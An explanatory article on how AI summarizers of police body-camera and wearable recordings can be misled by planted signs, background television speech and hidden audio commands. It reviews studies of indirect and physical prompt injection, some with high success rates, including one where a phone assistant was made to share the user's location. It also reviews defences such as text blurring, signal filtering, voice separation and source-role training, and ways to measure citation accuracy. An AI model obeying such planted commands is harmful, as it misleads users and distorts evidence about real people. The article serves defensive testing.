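Misinforming content makes a false claim about the scene. Suppose a customer slips in a shop, and an employee puts out a "Wet floor" sign before an officer with a body camera arrives. A summary saying that the shop had warned its customers would be wrong, even though the sign is visible in the footage. This trick is older than AI and could fool the officer too. The false captions in VisualTextTrap similarly described things that hadn't happened.

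Commanding content is an instruction to the software, for example to leave a person out of its description. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a third party places instructions in material that the model processes for its user. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) treats it as a mistake about context, in which the model takes data for an instruction, and points out that no message is inherently one or the other. When a user asks for a summary of some emails, the model should report a request inside one of them, not carry it out.

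Body-camera recordings are full of commands. "Show me your hands" is an order to a suspect, but for the summarizer it is evidence of what the officer said. A filter that removed everything phrased as a command would remove the officer's orders, which may be the subject of a later complaint.

A loud radio or a wet-floor sign can distort a summary without containing any instruction, so a defence that only detects instructions will miss both. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for software agents, where a false bug report could lead an agent to install an attacker's package without telling it to. They consider this unsolved, partly because people fall for such reports too, which makes it hard to define what the agent should have done.

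A planted command can also misinform a model that doesn't obey it. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, placed objects with writing on them in three-dimensional scenes and sorted the models' descriptions into four groups. If a board in a suburban street tells the model to call the place a library, the model may:

- call it a library, as instructed
- describe the street as if it were a library seen from outside
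- describe a street with a board that calls it a library
- describe the street without any trace of the text

Li and Chen counted the first two outcomes as successful attacks. For a summary of evidence, describing both the street and the board is better than leaving the board out, because investigators may want to know that somebody put it there.

### Photographs from smart glasses

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) is the most relevant study of planted signs. It concerns smart glasses that answer questions about what the wearer is looking at, and tested 12 vision-language models in six scenarios. The planted text was meant to make the model refuse to describe a scene, give the wrong direction to an exit, call a staircase safe, use offensive language, describe a person unfairly or put a negative slant on an event.

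The researchers first added text to 600 digital images, 100 for each scenario. They then printed the text, put it up in real indoor settings and took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses. They report success rates of up to 96% in the digital simulation and 60% in physical scenes.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave the wrong answer without attributing it to the planted text. If the exit was on the left, "right" would count, but "a note on the wall gives the direction as right" would not, because the user could still judge whether to trust the note. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the answers by these rules. It could check an exit direction fairly easily, but deciding whether an event description is unfairly negative is more subjective.

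The table shows how often planted text succeeded in the photographs, for five of the models.

| Model | 1 m away | 2.5 m away | Bright light | Dim light | From the front | From 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 28.6% | 55.4% | 48.2% | 61.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 28.6% | 48.2% | 39.3% | 43.8% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 29.7% | 35.7% | 33.9% | 36.6% | 28.6% |
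| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0.0% | 17.9% | 12.5% | 15.2% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 5.4% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

Distance mattered most, probably because writing fills less of the picture from farther away. Dim light and an oblique view usually lowered the rates by a few percentage points. A body camera passing a sign across a room would be at less risk than camera glasses whose wearer is standing in front of it.

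The 60% figure seems to be an average over scenarios with very different results. In bright photographs taken within two metres, Qwen3-VL-235B failed every time in the refusal, exit and staircase scenarios. Slanting an event was much harder, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable at 30.7%. But the same model described a person unfairly in 92.3% of cases, while seven of the 12 models never did. Much of a police report describes people, so the choice of model could matter a great deal.

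These percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of 1/26, which suggests each comes from only 26 photographs. The models tested are also behind the best current ones, though bigger models were not necessarily safer. The largest Qwen model was among the easiest to mislead.

The tests also favored the attacker in one respect, because the user asked about the same thing the planted text addressed. A request to summarize an hour of video is broader, so the planted text would be only one of many things the summary could draw on. But it could also influence many more sentences in the output.

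### Drones, vehicles and rooms

Planted signs have also worked on models that control machines. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of up to 95.5% against a drone tracking objects, 81.8% against a self-driving system and 72.8% against a drone making an emergency landing, all in simulation. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate was above 87%.

In January 2026, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* reported tests of planted text on ten models in simulated cities and homes. Most success rates were above 70%. For six models steering a real vehicle, the rates were 80% to 98%. They fell sharply when the text was very small, far away or at a steep angle. In February, Li and Chen's study reported that planted text in real offices, homes and streets succeeded against two older models in 52.3% and 55.8% of pictures.

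The percentages in these studies aren't comparable, because the studies count success differently. The January study counts any response that contains the word the attacker wanted. That makes sense for a vehicle whose output is a driving command. But a model that answered a question with "there is a sign telling me to stop" would also count as hijacked, even though it described the scene correctly. The smart-glasses study would count the same answer as a failed attack.

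### Speech on top of a user's request

Sound can carry planted commands too. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents that take spoken requests and can use tools to do things such as send messages or change settings. In each of its 2,160 attack clips, which covered eight kinds of task, a user made a harmless request while a second voice or signal carried a different command. The agents ran in a closed test environment, where no real money or data was at risk.

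The average attack success rate ranged from 26.95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69.10% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's low rate is not good evidence that it is secure, because it may have missed many of the planted commands. Without any attack, it carried out only 42.0% of the users' own requests, compared with 93.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The attacks also distracted the agents. Under the type of attack that Gemini 3 Pro resisted best, it obeyed the planted command only 16.0% of the time, but its success rate on the user's request fell from 93.0% to 36.0%. Measuring only obedience would therefore understate the attack's harm.

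In physical tests, the clips generally worked less often as the source moved farther from the device or to its side. Some still worked when volunteers hadn't noticed or understood them. On a commercial phone, the researchers got the assistant to share the user's location with someone else.

Agents that take requests and recorders that write summaries are different products, but features such as Bee's Actions are bringing them closer.

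### Filtering suspicious scene text

Li and colleagues' first defence, TaCo-Guard, is meant to remove planted commands before the vision-language model receives the picture. Text-recognition software finds the writing in the image. A small language model then gives each piece of text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction. TaCo-Guard blurs any text that scores above 0.7 and passes the altered picture to the vision-language model.

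The filter worked well on the smart-glasses photographs. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate in the refusal, exit and staircase scenarios fell from 100% to between 11.5% and 15.3%. For Gemini 3 Flash, unfair descriptions of people fell from 92.3% to 3.8%, and slanted descriptions of events fell from 30.7% to 11.5%. In a few cases, the filter helped little or not at all.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an overly aggressive filter could remove useful information. They expect theirs to remove little because it blurs selectively, but they give no measurements of the loss. They also didn't test the filter against an attacker who knew how it worked. They describe both of their defences as prototypes.

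A filter of this kind has two weaknesses when the footage is evidence. First, many genuine signs are instructions, such as "Do not enter" or "Staff only", and the scoring model could mistake one for an attack. The summarizer would then receive a blurred rectangle, even though the most important fact in a trespassing case may be whether such a sign was there. Second, a false notice, such as a real wet-floor sign planted to mislead, could pass with a low score because it contains no instruction.

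Keeping the original footage and a list of everything the filter blurred would reduce the first problem, because a reviewer could check whether the filter had hidden an attack or a real warning. The list would not help reviewers find false notices that the filter had let through.

Li and Chen tried other ways of catching suspicious text in their simulated scenes. Without a defence, attacks in those scenes succeeded in 63.1% and 65.1% of cases.

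| Defence | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Tell the model to ignore instructions in the image | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| Have the model identify and disregard planted instructions first | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Check whether the object's position looks physically possible | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Check whether the object looks consistent from several viewpoints | 50.9% | 50.4% |

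Checking an object's geometry can expose text that floats in the air, but a sheet of paper on a wall is physically possible and looks consistent from every angle. These checks seem better suited to badly faked images than to real objects.

A fifth defence asked the model to output a code word if the picture contained any instructions. It missed every planted text and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of clean pictures. Li and Chen suggest that the planted instruction also overrode the check. This is a good reason to use separate software for the check, as TaCo-Guard does, though a separate language model can also misjudge text written to mislead it.

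### Detecting abnormal signals inside the model

Blurring text also removes any useful information it contains, so researchers have looked for ways to weaken only its harmful influence. Li and colleagues' second defence compares the model's internal signals for the original picture with those for the version blurred by TaCo-Guard. Where the two differ unusually strongly, it moves the original signals towards those for the blurred version.

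They tried this on two models and one task, giving directions to an exit. The attack's success rate fell from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the change probably amounts to a single photograph. TaCo-Guard alone produced the same figures for both models, so the tests show no added protection. The detector also depends on the filter for its comparison. If the filter leaves a false notice unblurred, the two versions look the same at that spot and the detector has nothing to correct. As with the filter, nobody tested the detector against an informed attacker or measured how much it harms performance in ordinary use.

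Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, describe a more developed method that doesn't need a cleaned copy of the picture. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers the user's question as usual. Meanwhile, AVERT compares the picture's internal signals with statistics from ordinary pictures and finds the few directions in which they differ most.
2. AVERT recalculates how probable the answer would be without those directions. It also calculates how probable the same answer would be if the user had asked something unrelated, such as the capital of France.
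3. If the answer becomes much less probable without the abnormal directions, or stays probable under the unrelated questions, AVERT has the model answer again with those directions removed. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

AVERT replaces each image signal **v** with **v** − **WW**ᵀ**v**, where the columns of **W** are the abnormal directions. This removes only the part of the signal that lies along those directions. It doesn't change how the model processes the user's question.

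With AVERT, average attack success across four models fell from 86–90% to at most 0.6%. The models kept at least 96% of their usual performance on 13 ordinary tests, which included reading documents, charts and scene text. During development, AVERT wrongly flagged about 5% of answers to clean pictures. This is a much smaller loss than switching off a model's ability to read would cause, and the paper measures it, which the smart-glasses study does not.

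However, the attacks were digital changes to the image that force a particular output, not signs in a room. In the main tests, the attackers also knew the model but not the defence, so the 0.6% doesn't apply to someone who designs an attack around AVERT.

AVERT would probably struggle to detect a printed false notice, because it looks for signals that ordinary pictures rarely produce, and ordinary pictures often contain printed signs. The test with unrelated questions also uses only the first four tokens of the answer, roughly its first few words. That is enough to recognize an answer unrelated to the question, but it would be little help in finding one false sentence in the middle of a two-page report.

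### Separating and verifying voices

Liu and colleagues propose an audio defence called CADV, which checks a recording before the agent acts on a request. It splits the recording into a main voice and a second track. If the second track is loud enough to matter, CADV compares the two voices, then transcribes the second track to check whether it contains meaningful words or only something like a laugh. It blocks the input if the second track contains meaningful speech from a different speaker. Users don't have to register their voice beforehand.

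The average success rate across the ten types of attack fell from about 49% to 14%. The most successful type still worked 33.95% of the time, down from 81.55%. In a comparison on one model, CADV did better than two defences that only changed the agent's instructions.

How often CADV blocks harmless requests depends on who else is talking. The researchers measured this by mixing such requests with background recordings from different places.

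| Background | Requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Public station | 0.0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
| Bus | 1.0% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14.0% |
| Office meeting | 35.0% |

An assistant that wrongly blocked a third of requests would be close to useless in a meeting. The problem is worse for a summarizer, because blocking every passage where someone talked over the officer would remove many of the most heated moments of an incident.

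Liu and colleagues didn't test attackers who had adapted to CADV. They warn that CADV may be less reliable if an attacker replays the user's voice or uses a good clone of it, and they leave such attacks to future work. A recording of the user could defeat the comparison because both tracks would seem to come from the same person.

The separation step could still be useful if the software labelled the second voice instead of blocking it. The summary could keep the witness's words, and the agent would act on them only if the owner agreed. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful requests, though they acknowledge that this is a burden. For a wearable that creates calendar entries, one question before each doubtful entry seems reasonable. Confirmation can stop an unwanted action, but it won't correct a false sentence in a summary that nobody checks.

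### Marking the scene as data

A developer can tell the model that nothing in the recording has authority over it, rather than trying to recognize each attack. The simplest way is to add a sentence to the standing instructions. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tests a version stating that instructions inside images do not come from the user. The attack's success rate fell from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 11% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sentence is worth including because it is so easy to add, but its effect varies greatly between models.

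SecPO builds the distinction into the model by training. Chat systems already give each message a role, such as "user" for a person's request. Chen and colleagues use an additional role, "input", for untrusted material. They then put commands into that material and train the model to answer as the original model would have answered without them. In their notation, the target for a tampered input is

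π_oracle(· | x_inj) = π_undef(· | x_clean),

where π_undef is the original, undefended model, x_clean is the untampered input, x_inj is the same input with a command added, and π_oracle is an ideal model that ignores the command completely. No such ideal model exists, but during training the developers have the clean input, so they can calculate how it would respond.

The training used only text, yet the protection carried over to images. An attack that kept adjusting its text to the defended model never succeeded, even with up to 1,600 attempts per case. Against the undefended model, it succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the goal. Accuracy on questions about ordinary document images fell from 96.0% to 95.2% after the training. This is the strongest result for any of these defences against an attacker who can keep probing it. However, the result comes from tests with writing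 added to document images, and the best text-only attacks still succeeded in up to 13.3% of cases.

For a summarizer, processing a planted instruction as data without obeying it is a better goal than ignoring it completely. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two goals, but their training doesn't target the first. If somebody hangs up a poster telling AI systems to leave out a person, the report should include both the person and the poster. A model that has learned to answer as if the poster weren't there might leave out evidence of an attempt to tamper with the record.

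SecPO also requires someone to label the trusted and untrusted material correctly. That is easy for a recording, since everything in it can go under "input" while the request for a summary comes from the user. But the same label then covers the witness, the officer, the television and the wet-floor sign. It can keep the software from following instructions from any of them, but the system still needs source roles to tell them apart.

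In a cascaded system, transcribing an instruction from a background television may make the model more likely to follow it than if the model had received it as sound. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much more likely to obey text than the same words in another form. When a written message and a picture of text gave conflicting instructions, six models followed the written message between twice and 300 times as often. Planted commands also succeeded more often as text than as speech, at 27.3% versus 1.3% on one audio model and 50.5% versus 15.8% on another.

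Zhang and colleagues use this difference as a defence by turning untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. They tested it against automated attackers that could adapt to it and seven human experts who spent 144 hours in total attacking it. When they used every attack found, the defence reduced the attack success rate on banking tasks from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

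How much performance drops depends on how exactly the model has to read. The drop was no more than 2.1 percentage points on customer-service tasks. On software repair, where one wrong character can ruin the result, two of the three models lost 9 or 10 points. A transcript containing a number plate or a drug dose needs the same precision.

The method does not protect against planted text that is already in an image, such as a sign filmed by a body camera. It may also become less effective as developers train models to follow instructions in images. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models on harmless instructions in images, attacks in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

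None of these methods can establish whether a notice is true. In the case of the slip in the shop, even a model that treated the sign purely as data could report only that a "Wet floor" sign was standing there when the officer arrived. Someone would have to ask a witness or check the shop's own camera to find out whether the sign was there when the customer fell.

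## Measuring whether statements are traced to the right source

A developer who adds a filter or source labels to a summarizer needs a way to tell whether they work. The usual measures of speech software can't show this. A recognizer that transcribes a background film perfectly has a word error rate of zero, even if the summary then reports the film's plot as part of a police call.

### Word errors and speaker errors

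Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with a reference, normally a transcript that a person has written or corrected. It counts the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recognizer replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference.

WER counts correctly transcribed television dialogue as an error only if the reference transcript leaves it out. The constructed transcript of the disturbance call contains 61 words, nine of them from the television drama. Suppose a recognizer gets all 61 right. If the reference includes the television, the WER is 0%. If the reference leaves it out, the nine words count as additions, and the WER is 9/52, or 17.3%. A tester can therefore use WER to penalize background speech, but only by deciding beforehand which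 speech is background. Leaving out the television would also penalize a recognizer for transcribing a news broadcast that later establishes when a fight happened.

Diarisation error rate (DER) is the length of time for which the software missed speech, detected speech where there was none, or gave speech the wrong speaker label, divided by the total speech time in the reference. The calculation does not take into account which words were spoken.

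*Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) compares several measures that score words and speaker labels together. The best known, cpWER, joins up everything each real speaker said and everything the software put under each label, then pairs speakers with labels in the way that gives the fewest word errors. A stricter version, tcpWER, only matches words that are close enough in time, which matters in long recordings where common words recur. DI-cpWER corrects the speaker labels before counting errors, so the gap between it and cpWER shows how many errors come from mixed-up speakers.

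The table applies these measures to the constructed transcript, assuming that the recognizer got every word right and that the reference includes the television.

| Measure | Television has its own label | Television line labelled as the resident |
|---|---|---|
| WER, ignoring speakers | 0% | 0% |
| DER | 0% | Above 0% |
| cpWER | 0% | 29.5% |
| DI-cpWER | 0% | 0% |

The 29.5% comes from 18 errors in 61 words, with nine words missing from the television's speech and nine extra words in the resident's. This figure is a useful warning because a diarisation error of this kind would attribute the threat to the resident.

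The middle column is more troubling because every measure gives a perfect score, although nothing in the transcript shows that "Speaker 4" is a television. cpWER can't penalize this, because it uses whichever pairing of speakers and labels produces the fewest errors. Changing the label to "civilian" or "householder" wouldn't change the score.

WER is also a poor guide to how much harm an error does. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians rate how far transcription errors in 298 patient remarks would change their understanding of the patient's condition. WER and the other existing measures correlated only weakly with these ratings. Changing "is" to "isn't" in a remark about extra bleeding is a single-word error, but it reverses the meaning. The researchers then tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the same judgment, and it matched the clinicians' agreed ratings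 in 90% of 50 test cases. That makes it a much better measure of transcription errors, but it works by comparing two versions of the words, so it would find no error in a correctly transcribed film.

### Checking citations fact by fact

Instead of grading the transcript, a tester can check each statement in the output against the recording. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, do this with a test called MURGAT. A model answers a question about a video and must cite a modality and a time span for each claim, for example the audio from 0:42 to 0:46. Human or AI judges then grade the answer in three steps:

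1. **Find the verifiable sentences.** These describe something observable in the input, such as an action, a sound or on-screen text. The judges set aside sentences that only draw a conclusion.
2. **Split them into atomic facts.** Each fact is the smallest claim that someone could check separately, with names in place of pronouns. It keeps the citations of the sentence it came from.
3. **Check the citations.** The judges decide whether the cited segments together fully support the fact, and which of the segments contribute to that support.

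A verifiable sentence without a citation skips the last two steps but lowers the score for coverage:

Coverage = verifiable sentences with at least one citation / all verifiable sentences

The other scores use only the sentences that have citations. Because a fact can have several citations, precision counts each pairing of a fact with a citation:

Precision = pairings in which the citation supports the fact / all pairings

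Recall = facts that their citations fully support / all facts

Attribution = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Combined score = coverage × attribution

Suppose a summary has ten verifiable sentences and gives citations for eight, so coverage is 80%. Those eight sentences contain 20 facts, and the citations fully support 16 of them, so recall is also 80%. Of 25 pairings of a fact with a citation, the citation supports the fact in 15, so precision is 60%. Attribution is 68.6%, and the combined score is 54.9%.

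The table shows results for two models on Video-MMMU, a set of video questions that often depend on detailed visuals such as graphs.

| | Gemini-3-Pro, human judges | Gemini-3-Pro, AI judges | Gemini-2.5-Flash, human judges | Gemini-2.5-Flash, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 59.7% | 63.4% | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Attribution | 24.8% | 67.3% | 32.5% | 63.4% |
| Combined score | 16.3% | 41.8% | 21.8% | 41.5% |
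| Correct answers | 86.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% | 84.9% |

When people graded the answers, Gemini-3-Pro got 86.0% of the sampled questions right but had a combined score of only 16.3%. That contrast rests on just 20 human-graded examples, ten each from the Video-MMMU and WorldSense datasets. Accuracy on ten questions can't be 86.0%, so that figure apparently comes from a larger sample. The combined score also differs from the product of the two averages it combines, which would be 14.8%, presumably because the researchers multiplied the scores for each answer before averaging.

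The AI judges graded answers to 100 different examples from each set and gave much higher attribution scores. Either those examples were easier to cite or the AI judges were more lenient. On the examples that people had also graded, the correlation between AI and human scores was 0.97 for coverage, but only 0.65 for precision and 0.59 for recall. Gemini-3-Pro's true attribution score is therefore uncertain, but both the human and AI judges found that correct answers did not always have correct citations.

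MURGAT exposes some errors that a reader could easily miss. For example, models that received only the pictures cited the soundtrack in up to 31.6% of their citations. Wan and colleagues also had a model work through explicit steps and check each one against the video. On WorldSense, this raised the combined score by an average of 9.6 points but lowered the share of correct answers by 7.4 points.

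### Citing pictures and documents

*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) tests citations to separate images and text documents rather than to moments in a recording. Its questions come from Reddit posts with a photograph, such as one asking what a metal part is for. A model retrieves related images and documents, then writes a long answer with a numbered citation for each statement. An AI judge gives each sentence 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. Recall is the average support a sentence gets from all its citations together, and precision is the average support it gets from each one separately.

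The four models cited text much better than images. Their combined scores for recall and precision ranged from 66.7% to 79.1% when they could retrieve only text, and from 17.0% to 53.1% when they could retrieve only images. When they could retrieve both, average precision fell from 46.9% to 26.8% for cited images, but only from 75.2% to 71.9% for cited text.

When the models first wrote down what each image or document contained, without seeing the question, average precision for images in the mixed setting rose considerably, to 56.0%. This supports extracting statements before writing a summary, because a model that hasn't been given the question is less likely to skew its description towards a convenient answer.

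A summarizer given a transcript and video frames also works from text and pictures, so its citations to frames may well be less reliable than its citations to speech. MAVIS isn't direct evidence for this, since it contains no audio or video, and its four models are well behind current ones.

### Support and cause

MURGAT and MAVIS both measure whether a cited source supports a statement, but the model may have written the statement because of a different source. Suppose the television drama in the constructed example had also mentioned a knife. The drama could lead a model to write that the man might have had a knife, and the model could then cite the dispatcher's message about a possible knife. The citation would support the statement even though the statement came from the drama.

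*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it helped produce the statement, though the contributive sources it considers are training data. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes a similar distinction, calling a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the answer also depended causally on that document.

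Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a model can answer correctly but cite the wrong source. A small open model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the doctored passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved for 2.9%.

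To find out what a model relied on, a tester can remove part of the input and see how the output changes. This is awkward with a recording, because cutting out a second of sound shifts everything after it. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, a paper first released in April 2026 and later revised, replace the second with silence or black frames of the same length. They keep the model's original answer fixed and calculate how probable each of its words would have been without the hidden material:

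Drop = average log-probability with the full input − average log-probability with parts hidden

They then subtract the average drop caused by hiding the same number of randomly chosen seconds. The difference, which they call lift, shows whether the chosen seconds mattered more than others.

Hiding each second in turn takes many runs of the model. OmniTrace avoids this by reading the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model writes. For each sentence, it adds up the weights on each second of sound or video across the last third of the model's layers. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the parts it picked out had 77% to 96% of the effect of those found by hiding every part in turn, a method that needed 16 to 41 extra runs per question.

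Asking the same model to cite its sources worked much less well. The model gave a valid time span in only 38% of its answers about audio and 31% of those about video. Of the 120 audio answers that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. On audio, hiding the seconds OmniTrace selected reduced the answer's probability 3.1 times as much as hiding the seconds the model cited. This varies between models, and on MiniCPM-o 4.5 the video seconds the model cited mattered more than those OmniTrace selected.

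Checking summaries with OmniTrace requires access to the model's attention weights, which companies that sell models through an online service don't normally provide. OmniTrace also treats each second of sound as a single unit. If a resident talks over a television, replacing that second with silence removes both voices, so the result can't show which one the model relied on. Yan and colleagues tested video without its soundtrack, so their results don't cover a model given both the sound of a remark and the picture of who made it.

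### False statements with a real source

Even a perfect version of these checks would pass the invented threat in the constructed example. Suppose a summary reads "A man said he would come back that night and finish it" and cites the audio at 21:14:13. The words came from a television line, and nobody at the house made a threat. But the citation gives the right modality and time, and the line supports the sentence almost word for word. Replacing the line with silence would probably make the sentence much less likely, which would show that the line caused it.

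A strict judge might object if the summary named the resident's brother, because the television line doesn't identify anyone. If the summary says "a man" instead, the judge has no reason to object based on the cited words. The sentence is still misleading, because a reader of a police report will assume it means the man at the door.

For most questions about videos, this isn't a flaw in MURGAT. If someone asks what a programme contains, a line of dialogue is the right evidence. MURGAT is designed to count audio and on-screen text as observable, whatever their role in the scene. But a police report also claims, usually implicitly, that the events happened to the people present.

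A source-role check tests whether a summary traces its statements to the right source. Someone first marks the role of each sound, sign and screen in the recording. A judge then compares these with the roles given in the summary, as in this table.

| Statement in the summary | Does the cited line support it? | Is the source role right? |
|---|---|---|
| A man said he would come back that night and finish it. | Yes | No, it came from the television |
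| A television character spoke of a man coming back that night to finish it. | Yes | Yes |
| The officer photographed the door. | No, the officer only planned to | Yes |

The photograph example shows why the role check can't replace the citation check. The officer spoke the cited line, so the source is right, but the line doesn't support the statement. A statement should pass only if it gets "yes" in both columns. The share of supported statements that also have the right role would be a simple score to report next to MURGAT's.

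If the people marking the recording can't tell where a voice came from, a summary that calls it "an unidentified voice" should be marked correct. If they can tell, that answer should be counted separately from right and wrong ones, because it is less useful than the right answer but much less harmful than a wrong one. If it were marked correct in both cases, a system could get a perfect score by calling every voice unidentified.

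An AI judge may need help telling the main speaker from background voices. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can answer questions about a main speaker while refusing those about bystanders. Removing a written description of the main speaker hurt performance on the bystander questions much more than on the others, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models most dependent on the description. A judge that receives only a recording could therefore make the same mistake as the summarizer it is grading. Testers can avoid this by building the scene themselves, so they know where every sound came from.

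### How a planted-content test works

A planted-content test compares summaries of the same recording with and without known background material. For a police summarizer, it could work like this:

1. Actors perform scripted scenes, so the testers know what each person said and did.
2. The testers make a second version of each recording that differs only in a planted item, such as a line from a film, a passer-by's remark or a sign.
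3. Both versions also contain a background event that the summary should report, such as a shout for help from the next room.
4. The system summarizes both versions with the same instructions and settings.
5. People who don't know which version they are reading mark whether each item appears as fact, appears with its correct source, or is absent.

The planted items should be plausible, like the threat in the constructed example and unlike the frog. Each item also needs a detail that appears nowhere else in the scene, so the readers can recognize it in the summary.

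To add television sound to a scene, testers can play the film in the empty room, record it with the same device, and mix that recording into the original scene. The added sound then has the echo and loudspeaker sound of a real television, while the actors' words stay identical in both versions. The mixture still isn't completely natural, because people raise their voices over a television and some recorders adjust their volume automatically. A smaller set of scenes recorded with the television on would show whether these differences matter. Signs are harder to match than sound, because a digitally added sign can affect a model differently from a real one.

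Two rates summarize the results:

False-report rate = planted items reported as fact / all planted items

Omission rate = relevant background events left out / all relevant background events

Without the second rate, a system that deleted everything except the officer's voice would look excellent. Omissions are also harder for reviewers to spot. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a doctor can see a false statement in a note and delete it, but has to remember the consultation to notice that something is missing. The paper cites an evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences in AI-written medical summaries, which found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

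The version without the planted item is also essential, because a model might write that a man made threats only because such reports often include them. In one variant of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan added words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage every time without the added words and in 78.9% to 89.6% of cases with them, so adding them made the citation less common. Without the comparison, those rates would have looked like strong evidence that the planted words had worked.

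### An example with invented numbers

Suppose testers make 200 pairs of recordings, each with one planted television line and one relevant background event. They try three systems. System A sends an unlabelled transcript to a language model, System B first deletes all speech except the officer's and the nearest person's, and System C labels every source. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | System A | System B | System C |
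|---|---|---|---|
| Planted line reported as fact, television added | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Same claim made without the television | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Relevant background event left out, television added | 20 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 24 of 200 |

System A's false-report rate is 9.0%. It made the same claims in 1.0% of cases without the television, so the television accounts for about 8 percentage points of that rate. System C's difference is 1 point, but this reflects only four cases against two and could easily be chance. System B never reported the television as fact, but it left out three-quarters of the events that mattered, perhaps including a shout for help. Most police departments would have good reason to prefer System C.

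System B's zero doesn't mean that its true false-report rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

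p ≈ 3/n

With 200 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. At that rate, a department that produced 10,000 reports a year from homes with a television on could get as many as 150 with a false statement from a programme. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The rule works only if the trials are independent. If the testers had made their 200 recordings by adding ten different film lines to each of 20 acted scenes, a system that handled one line well might handle all ten well because the scene was easy. In the worst case, the ten results for each scene would always agree, so there would effectively be only 20 trials and the bound would be about 14%. Summarizing one recording 200 times would be even less informative, because it would show only how much the system's output varies for that recording.

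Khan and Bhuyan deal with the same problem in their citation experiment, where one answer could contain up to seven claims. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly drew whole questions at random, keeping each question's claims together. Testers of a summarizer could do the same with whole scenes.

The bound also applies only to recordings like those in the test. A system that passed with American police dramas in the background might fail with a podcast, a video call or a television program in another language. The bound is even less informative about deliberate attacks.

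### What published tests cover

Several published tests include parts of this design, but none found so far includes all of it for summaries. The closest is *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which added background noise or other people's speech, at three levels, to 272 medical consultations with actors as patients. Whisper transcribed each version, and a language model turned the transcript into a structured note, using the same settings every time. GPT-5.2 then compared the notes with a list of facts that doctors had checked.

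On the original recordings, GPT-5.2 rated 13.6% of the notes unsafe. The quietest steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. Background speech was far more harmful, with 66.9% of notes unsafe at the quietest level and 78.7% at the middle one. These large effects are good evidence that testing a summarizer only on clean recordings isn't enough. The share of unsafe notes is high partly because a single major error was enough for a note to be rated unsafe.

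The study doesn't show how many of the errors came from the added speech itself. In one example, a patient described an ache in the right ankle. The transcript of the noisy version also contained a question about blood in the stool and a mention of a diabetes drug, "I take Metformin". Those words could have come from the background recording, or Whisper could have invented them. A planted-content test would settle this, because the testers would know every word they had added.

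Jiang and colleagues also tried discarding any quoted evidence that doesn't match the transcript exactly. This should remove claims the language model invented, but not a film line the recognizer transcribed.

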